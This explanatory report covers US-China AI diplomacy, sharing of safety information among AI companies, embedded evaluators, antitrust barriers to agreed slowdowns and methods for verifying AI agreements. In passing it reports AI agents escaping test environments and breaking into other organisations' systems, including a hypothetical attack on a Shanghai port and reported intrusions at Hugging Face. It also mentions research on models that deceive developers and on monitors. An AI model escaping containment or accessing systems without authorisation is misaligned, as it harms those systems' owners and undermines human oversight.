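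Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed who was ahead, that America was leading "by a lot", and that Xi had been surprised. If so, the leaders exchanged unreliable information about capabilities, since each had reason to exaggerate. The British institute's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests a smaller lead, at least in hacking.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The governments also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing did not comment at first, but by the next day both governments had confirmed the channel and said they would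 speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies only on his account. The promise would go further than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it leaves "involved" and "major" undefined. A commander with ten seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets would count as involved, and each government could decide for itself which operations are major.

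Some of these agreements are therefore on firmer ground than others.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue on AI (May) | Trump and Bessent described it in interviews; the White House listed it in September | The foreign ministry announced it on 19 May |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | The White House announced it | The government confirmed it a day later |
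| The term "super intelligence" (September) | The White House said both leaders would use it | Mao Ning still spoke of "artificial intelligence" in November |
| Leaving AI "exactly where it is" (September) | Trump said this was China's position too | Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" |
| People in military decisions (November) | Bessent announced it | Xi's general call for human control in September fits it |

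Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports Trump's remark about leaving AI where it is, by which he seems to have meant that neither country wanted new restrictions. Xi's words were vague enough to be compatible with that, but most people would hear them as support for some limits, so it matters which leader is speaking.

### The chip rule

Reuters dates the Commerce Department's rule to three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while Tseng dates it a day earlier, the same day as the San Francisco Declaration. The rule aims to stop companies headquartered in China, or in other countries the United States considers a concern, from using data centres in third countries to get access to advanced American chips. Export controls had concentrated on where the chips were, but a developer in Hangzhou can train a model on chips in another country, so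 controls on shipping hardware leave a large gap.

Chinese buyers can still get some American chips with a licence. Bessent said the most advanced of these was Nvidia's H200, the company's second-best type, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. If he is right, the controls are partly pushing China to do without American suppliers, which would weaken the controls over time. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, though.

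Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new curbs on chips among the things that could test the improvement in relations. The leaders met anyway, which suggests that both governments are prepared to talk about accidents while fighting over hardware. The meeting is also some evidence that neither treats the talks as a reward for good behaviour in the race.

The rule also affects what the United States could later offer China in exchange for restraint, since chips are among the few things it still has to trade. But nobody has publicly linked chip licences to safety promises from China. Without that link, tightening the rule slows China's AI development and gives China no reason to hold back voluntarily.

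### Who answers the phone?

When the incident channel was announced, the White House had not said how it would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would justify using it, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed the risks of out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors.

These gaps matter because the channel would have to work quickly. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the computers of a port in Shanghai. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers. American officials could call to explain that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. To be believed, the Americans would have to offer something that China could check or that an attacker would be reluctant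 to give, such as the agent's logs, proof that the company had shut it down, or help repairing the port's systems.

The logs would be safety information because they would help the Chinese fix the vulnerability, but they would also be capability information because they would show that an American model could break into a well-defended port and how long it took. An official with no agreed rules about what to disclose would probably send a bland message and ask the lawyers about the rest. That might be enough to prevent retaliation if relations were good, but the channel is mainly meant for times when relations are poor.

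Even with little trust, the two sides could agree in advance on much of how they would report AI incidents to each other. They would need named duty officers, a short list of incidents that require a call, a minimum set of facts to include, and a rehearsal every few months. The absence of these details from a summit announcement is only weak evidence that they haven't been settled, since governments often leave them to officials.

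### Managing a race, putting on a show or moving towards limits

The evidence best fits the view that the channel is meant to manage the risks of a race that Washington and Beijing both intend to continue. Bessent came close to saying this when he said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

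Managing the risks could still change how fast states race. In the earlier invented game, one racer brings a 10% chance of disaster and two bring 15%. Suppose a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 6. If both states race, each gets −0.4 on average, and neither gains by stopping alone. If both hold back, each gets 0.5, and neither gains by starting to race, which would bring only 0.4.

If a good channel helps both pairs contain accidents and reduces the harm from a disaster to 4.5, the pair that was racing does better, at about −0.18 each. But for the pair that was holding back, starting to race now has a payoff of 0.55, more than the 0.5 from holding back, so both states race and also end up at about −0.18. A channel therefore helps states that would race anyway but can hurt states that were holding back for fear of disaster. The United States and China look much more like the racing pair,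 so the channel is probably worth having. The numbers are made up, though, and the game leaves out the benefits a channel would have if it also prevented a mistaken war.

A more cynical view is that this cooperation is diplomatic show. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the September visit as marked "more by pomp than substance", and the White House announced the channel alongside coal purchases and two pandas. The 2024 dialogue also began with friendly words and led to little. Each leader had other reasons to want a good meeting. After the May summit, *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

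If Beijing wanted the talks to head off export controls, they failed, since the chip rule arrived in November. Beijing still went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests it saw some value in the talks themselves. Both governments also have reason to fear a misunderstood accident. The channel may well have begun as something to announce, but officials could still make it useful.

The most hopeful view is that these promises are first steps towards limits on AI. Since 2024 they have expanded from control of nuclear weapons to a channel for incidents and then to military decisions in general. The nuclear precedent is mixed. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. But they kept building up their arsenals and didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, though the hotline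 may have helped them survive the build-up.

All the promises between the United States and China so far concern how people use AI or respond to accidents. None limits how capable a model either side may build or how much computing power it may use, and none sets a minimum period of testing. Trump publicly opposed new curbs before the September summit. Xi has talked about human control, but that falls far short of accepting inspectors in Chinese data centres. Of the three views, this one currently has the least evidence. An agreed definition of a serious incident would be modest evidence for it, and any promise about training or testing would be much stronger evidence.

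### Weak agencies

When the United States and China fail to follow through on what their leaders announce, part of the reason may be that neither government has given the job to an agency with the authority and technical staff to do it. Distrust, which people usually blame, is surely part of the reason too.

The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side of the 2024 dialogue, with technology ministries in a supporting role. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. According to Geopolitechs, China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised discussion of risk. Diplomats cannot easily tell from a log file whether an agent escaped or someone sent it deliberately.

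By 2026 Bessent had become the main American voice on the subject, although the Treasury doesn't test AI models. The Commerce Department writes the chip rules and houses CAISI, the institute that tests models. Bessent had publicly said that he and the commerce secretary differed on restricting chips, but he played down the differences after Shenzhen. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether either department would keep a promise made by the other.

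The American government also depends on companies for its information. Bessent said in May that all of the leading AI companies' work with the government on safety had been "voluntary". If a company is slow to report an escaped agent, the American official on the incident channel may learn about it from Beijing. A legal duty to report serious incidents to a named agency would help with this problem, which better relations between the two presidents would not solve.

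Pax Silica offers a rough way to separate the effects of distrust from those of weak institutions. Its members trust each other far more than the United States trusts China, yet by August they too had produced few results, and questions about funding and oversight remained in December. Their slow progress suggests that distrust is not the only obstacle. The comparison is imperfect, because ports and factories take years to build and Pax Silica was less than a year old.

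The British and American AI safety institutes show what capable agencies can do. They tested a new Anthropic model together within seven months of signing their memorandum, because each had engineers, a testing programme and permission to talk to the other. Trust between the two countries also made this possible, but that trust had existed for decades before they had agencies that could use it to test a model. Washington and Beijing trust each other less, so they would need competent agencies even more, and each could start building them without waiting for the other.

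## Why do AI companies share some safety information and guard the rest?

Officials on an incident channel can pass on only what companies have told them, so agreements between states depend on a handful of rival firms. Six of these firms have a standing arrangement to warn each other about attacks. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though neither lets them see everything.

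### What a company gains and loses

If Google discovers a way of phrasing questions that makes its chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, the same phrasing may well work on OpenAI's chatbot. Google loses little by warning OpenAI, because better safeguards hardly make a rival a greater competitive threat. Google also benefits, because an attack using any company's chatbot would damage all of them, and it can hope for a warning in return. Companies also have reason to share information to set common standards and keep public trust, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

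Sharing is riskier for a company when the information concerns its own failures or methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that keeps careful records of its near misses also creates evidence for such a suit, and it may look worse than a company that reports nothing because it never checked.

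### What the companies tell each other

The main channel between the companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, listed on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. These are vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at designing biological weapons. Warnings about capabilities also reveal a company's progress to its rivals, for example when it reports that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks.

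The agreement lets receivers use the shared information for only nine purposes, each tied to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to generate examples that train its own model to resist them, but it may not use a rival's hacking test to make its model better at hacking. These limits would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read the test will still know what is in it.

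Little is public about what members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared with each other. In February 2026, the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, such as a question about growing bacteria that could come from a student or a terrorist. In May the forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not say how many warnings or fixes there had been, or who had contributed. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member could use what others share without contributing, and outsiders would not know.

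The forum also has a more commercial use. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to spot distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

Companies have also dealt with each other directly. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, but they tested only models that were already public. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The three companies also want to found a standards body modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).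 FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that the companies plan to do without government oversight.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. Suppose a model in training starts probing another firm's servers. The company's internal controls should detect this, and a separate internal team should make sure the controls work and somebody fixes the problem. An independent outside evaluator then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on the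 findings.

Each layer produces compliance information, which the Accord sends to the board but does not require a company to show to competitors, the government or the public. The companies promise each other only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single method of testing, so one company could pass a much easier test than another. Gan, the economist who modelled three racing companies, found that the Accord does not slow the race.

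The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Its signatories also differ from the forum's members. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times, while xAI and Nvidia signed but are not in the forum. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government and the leading companies had already agreed on a framework for frontier models in August but kept the text private. A smaller developer that wanted to follow the framework would have had to guess what it required.

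### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers used to test models mostly by using them, as a customer might. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised them "employee-like access". The two companies later settled on quite different terms. In the table, METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers.

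| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Company computers, an office, and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
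| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto | Confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions |

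Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describe Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI has three assessors besides Apollo. METR will study alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models as they train. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication.

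Under one of OpenAI's conditions, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, the system's logs might establish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements,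 and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Better access would solve only part of the problem. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

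Anthropic's restriction on sharing model architecture shows how hard it is to separate safety information from know-how. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that evaluators may also work for other firms, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR's staff learned how each company designs its models, they could unintentionally pass know-how between rivals. But an architecture can affect safety, for instance if it lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. An evaluator judging whether Anthropic would notice a model plotting against it might need to know that.

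### What companies publish

The companies now publish much more about what goes wrong. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported testing incidents of their own. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic included alarming information it did not have to disclose.

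But the public doesn't get the full text. To review the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR used a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

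AI companies therefore seem to be disclosing more about incidents and risks while keeping details of computing power, training and architecture secret. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have been under unusual pressure, so the trend may not hold for other companies. The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor measure of openness, because it rises both when a company has more accidents and when the company hides fewer.

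### Why an agreement to go slower may be illegal

Companies face little risk under competition law (antitrust law in the US) when they share warnings, but more if they agree to slow down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the tests that American courts apply.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. A court must first find an agreement, and a company that pauses entirely on its own has made none, even if its rivals then pause too. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

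If Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court could well call it a restriction of output. Their subscribers would keep paying for older chatbots, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Under the per se rule, the companies couldn't defend the delay by arguing that it had averted a disaster. They would probably ask for the rule of reason, which courts sometimes apply to unfamiliar arrangements or to products that can't exist without some restraint. A sports league, for example, needs its teams to agree on rules.

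Felstead applies these tests to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett. Under this scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers do the same, and all of them resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
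| --- | --- |
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | In between; the auditor's independence might win the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The weakest part of the case is the alleged agreement. Courts have held that rivals who merely act in parallel do not break Section 1, and several executives saying similar things in public seems closer to that than to a contract. Even so, the suit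 may make companies more nervous about talking to each other, including at the regular meetings they promised in the Accord eleven days later.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both have a point. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust problems if companies avoid details such as planned release dates and prices, but an agreed slowdown is much riskier.

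The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is faster than legislation and doesn't permit competitors to collude in the name of safety. It would also fill the gap left in December 2024, when the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. But guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, as Felstead notes, and private plaintiffs brought the September suit. A new administration can also abandon the guidance.

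He sees merit in an exemption modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. A draft bill would do the same for the risks of frontier models, but it covers exchanging information and assistance, so it might not protect an agreement to pause. An older law on joint research wouldn't help much either, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. The experts are therefore probably right that guidance may well be enough for sharing information. To agree on a slowdown, companies would need Congress to permit or require it. Two governments that agreed to limit AI development, and passed laws to carry out the agreement, would remove the antitrust problem for their own companies, which the companies can't do themselves.

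### Rivalry, law or security?

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. What a company withholds from people it trusts helps show which reason matters more. Security is a good reason to keep a working jailbreak off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a vetted evaluator. Anthropic gives the evaluator METR access close to an employee's but still withholds its model architecture, and the most obvious explanation is rivalry. Reuters found the same concern in negotiations with evaluators, where both companies sought control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets.

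Rivalry doesn't explain OpenAI's rules about its staff very well. OpenAI could protect its trade secrets by redacting them, without deciding which engineers an assessor may freely talk to. Fear of lawsuits and bad press seems a better explanation, and that fear is reasonable for a company that California is suing. Antitrust law probably explains very little of what companies keep from the public, because it restricts arrangements between competitors.

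On this evidence, companies guard know-how mainly because of rivalry, and legal exposure matters most when they withhold information about incidents. Security explains a narrower set of secrets, such as instructions for weapons, though a company can easily cite it for the others too. Commercial and security reasons can also overlap, since a stolen training recipe would be both a commercial loss and a danger.

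The remedy depends on why companies withhold information. Where they hide incidents for fear of lawsuits, a legal duty to report them would work better if it also limited how plaintiffs may use the reports. Where they hide methods from rivals, the remedy would require them all to publish together, but foreign developers could still read everything without publishing anything themselves.

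## What can rivals share without helping each other race?

A government that wants its rival's AI to be safer but no more powerful has to choose carefully what it shares. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways in which joint safety research could backfire. First, the research could make AI more capable everywhere. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer, which makes the model both better behaved and more useful. Second, the research could help one side more than the other. Third, it could expose secrets that have little to do with AI, because working out how an AI system might attack a power grid requires knowing where the grid is weak. Fourth, a malicious partner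 could abuse its access, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then look for these dangers in four areas of research. They think rivals could most easily work together on verification, meaning ways of checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, and on shared protocols, such as a common procedure for reporting incidents. A tool that confirms how much computing power a training run used won't improve the next run, and a protocol mostly records what everyone already knows. Cooperation on verification also has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War.

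Joint computing infrastructure and joint evaluations look harder to share safely. Partners could use a shared cluster of chips to train a dangerous model as easily as to test one, although each might notice what the other was doing. Evaluations can involve weapons secrets and techniques for getting better performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues still don't advise rivals to avoid these areas.

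These are judgements rather than measurements, and protocols may be safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. Verification also becomes riskier when it moves from research to use, as two countries can design an inspection tool together and still refuse to let foreigners bring it into their data centres.

### From incident reports to model weights

The table extends this reasoning to seven things that one government might send another.

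| What a state shares | What the receiver learns | Does it help the receiver build more capable AI? | Does it show how close the race is? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | How a system failed and what stopped it | Hardly | A little, if they describe what the model managed to do |
| Test methods | How to look for a danger | Yes, if they include ways of getting the best out of a model | No, without the scores |
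| Safety techniques | How to make a model behave, or catch it misbehaving | Sometimes | Hardly |
| Security practice | How to protect models from thieves | No | No |
| Capability results | What the sender's models can do | A little, by showing what is possible | Yes |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do | Yes, greatly | Yes, for that model |
| Counts of chips | How much computing power the sender has | No | Partly, by limiting what the sender could have trained |

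Incident reports are probably the best place to start. Suppose an AI agent escaped from its test environment because engineers had left a password in a file. A rival that learns this can search its own files for passwords without getting any closer to a better model. The sender could leave out how quickly the agent broke into other systems and still pass on the useful part. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. They suggest that governments agree on what counts as an incident, which incidents require a report, and who should receive it. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need agreement on all three points.

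Only some test methods are safe to share, because a technique that helps testers can also help developers. The instruction to "think step by step" is one such technique, and some developers now build it into their products. Sharing a test of an AI's skill at designing weapons is also a problem, because it gives developers who want that skill a score to aim for. Rivals could more safely share tests for false or biased answers and methods for checking whether a score is reliable.

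Safety techniques vary even more in how safe they are to share. A monitor that watches an AI agent and blocks dangerous actions is fairly safe to share, especially if it makes the agent slower. A training method that makes a model better at following instructions is much less safe to share, because customers will pay for a model that does this well. The leading country might still want its rival to have the method if a runaway model in either country could harm both.

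Sharing security practices reveals almost nothing about a country's progress in AI. Bucknall and colleagues propose that countries agree on common standards for protecting a model's weights, or trained parameters, while keeping their own defences secret. States already cooperate on cryptographic standards in this way. Better security would keep powerful models away from criminals, but it would also make each country's laboratories harder to spy on, and spying is one of the few ways to check a rival's promises without its permission.

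Sharing capability results can make close rivals speed up if neither has promised to hold back. Two governments might reduce this danger by reporting only that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, not its score, though this would still reveal that such a model existed. Weights are the worst thing to share with a rival, because the rival can keep running the model, remove its safeguards and train it further.

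### What the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks

The best-known precedent for giving a rival a safety technique is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who cite work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the United States shared "basic designs" for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident that might start a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons.

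"Basic designs" suggests that the Americans passed on the idea and an outline of how to carry it out, rather than working locks or details of how a lock fitted inside an American warhead. Soviet engineers would still have had to develop locks for their own weapons. The case is therefore decent evidence that a leader will tell its rival about a safety idea, but much weaker evidence that rivals can share finished safety technology.

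The outline of a lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But a competent AI laboratory may need only the outline of a training method to use it, since there is nothing to manufacture. A closer AI equivalent of the lock would be a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights, or a switch that cuts an agent off from the internet.

Even a lock on nuclear weapons could feed an arms race indirectly, because a government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar worry that AI safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment. The United States evidently thought the risk worth taking with nuclear weapons. The decision would be harder with AI if both sides were holding back a product only because they couldn't make it safe.

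### Why rivals refuse inspections

Rivals can share chip counts without helping each other build anything. But a count is useful only if the other side can check it, and checking could reveal where the chips are and how their owner protects them.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement must be transparent enough for each side to see that the other is complying, but not so transparent that it leaves the inspected state insecure. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn the best way to attack it. If the two requirements conflict badly enough, no level of inspection will satisfy both.

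An invented example, simplified from their model, shows how this happens. Suppose a state can secretly try to build banned weapons. Each attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 30 more than a return to the arms race, so an attempt gains the state 2 on average. The other side can offer benefits worth up to 10 for compliance. The state loses those benefits if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons, or if the other side detects the attempt beforehand. It will comply only if the other side has at least an 11% chance of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If spies would detect such attempts only 5% of the time, the agreement needs inspections.

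If inspections raise the chance of detection to 30%, the state will comply for a reward of 5.4 or more. But inspections also reveal the state's weaknesses to the other side, which then has more to gain from tearing up the agreement and attacking. The other side will want to keep more of the 10 in return for staying in. If inspections add more than 4.6 to what it could gain by attacking, too little is left to reward the inspected state, and the agreement fails even though neither side wants an arms race.

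Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than to hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

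Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, or on leaders who thought they could win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks have so much influence because no acceptable inspection would satisfy them. This is plausible but hard to test, since a government that refuses inspections for political reasons will usually say it is protecting its security. But according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

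The problem looks severe for AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles. To learn what a company was training, an inspector would have to see its code, data and model weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal. The largest data centres are easier to count, like warships, because they cover a lot of ground and use a lot of power. Satellites and spies could probably keep track of them without anybody's consent, but that would reveal very little about the work inside.

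### Proving a limit without showing the work

Arms controllers have sometimes got around the problem with a narrow check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes one from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, and inspectors did not have to open the missile. No similar instrument exists for telling a harmless AI model from a dangerous one. It would be easier to build one that tells a small training run from a large one, and most proposals aim at something like that.

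In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that inspectors have to check both that a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses. They set out six largely independent layers of checks, and the table adds a seventh method, the zero-knowledge proof.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
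| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | A country may distrust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the power used | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers to analyse the results |
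| Zero-knowledge proofs | That someone carried out a stated calculation correctly | Cost |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| Spying | Hidden sites and projects | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The technical methods mostly follow the same steps. A country declares what its data centre has been doing, and a device records a hash of the data involved, which is a short string that changes if anybody alters the data but doesn't reveal their contents. This stops the country from changing its account afterwards. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. A sealed computer that both sides guard checks whether the data match the hashes and whether the work obeyed the rules. It gives the inspectors only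 the result, so they never take away the country's code.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose fingerprinting the traffic on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. Their design copies the signal with passive optical splitters and needs no processor that both sides trust. The goal is to make it infeasible to run a secret project and send out the results, though the design would not stop somebody from carrying them out on a disk. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap if it works.

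A bolder approach is to build enforcement into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to prove or restrict what the chip does. A Chinese buyer would worry that an American designer had left a backdoor in it. Rivals could design the processor together, or each could supply its own, and the chip would lock if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors this way might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% to 10%.

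Someone would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in a thousand finished devices very thoroughly. If a cheat slipped 1,000 tampered devices into the supply, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The chance falls to about 10% with 100 tampered devices and 0.1% with one. The check is therefore much better at protecting a limit on large training runs, which need many chips, than at protecting a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model. They also propose other safeguards, such as giving each buyer a random selection of devices.

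With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody would need to trust a device. It is a mathematical proof that somebody carried out a calculation as claimed, which others can check without seeing the private data used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies cost as the main obstacle. The cheaper alternatives either require trust in a hardware maker or another party, or give only statistical assurance.

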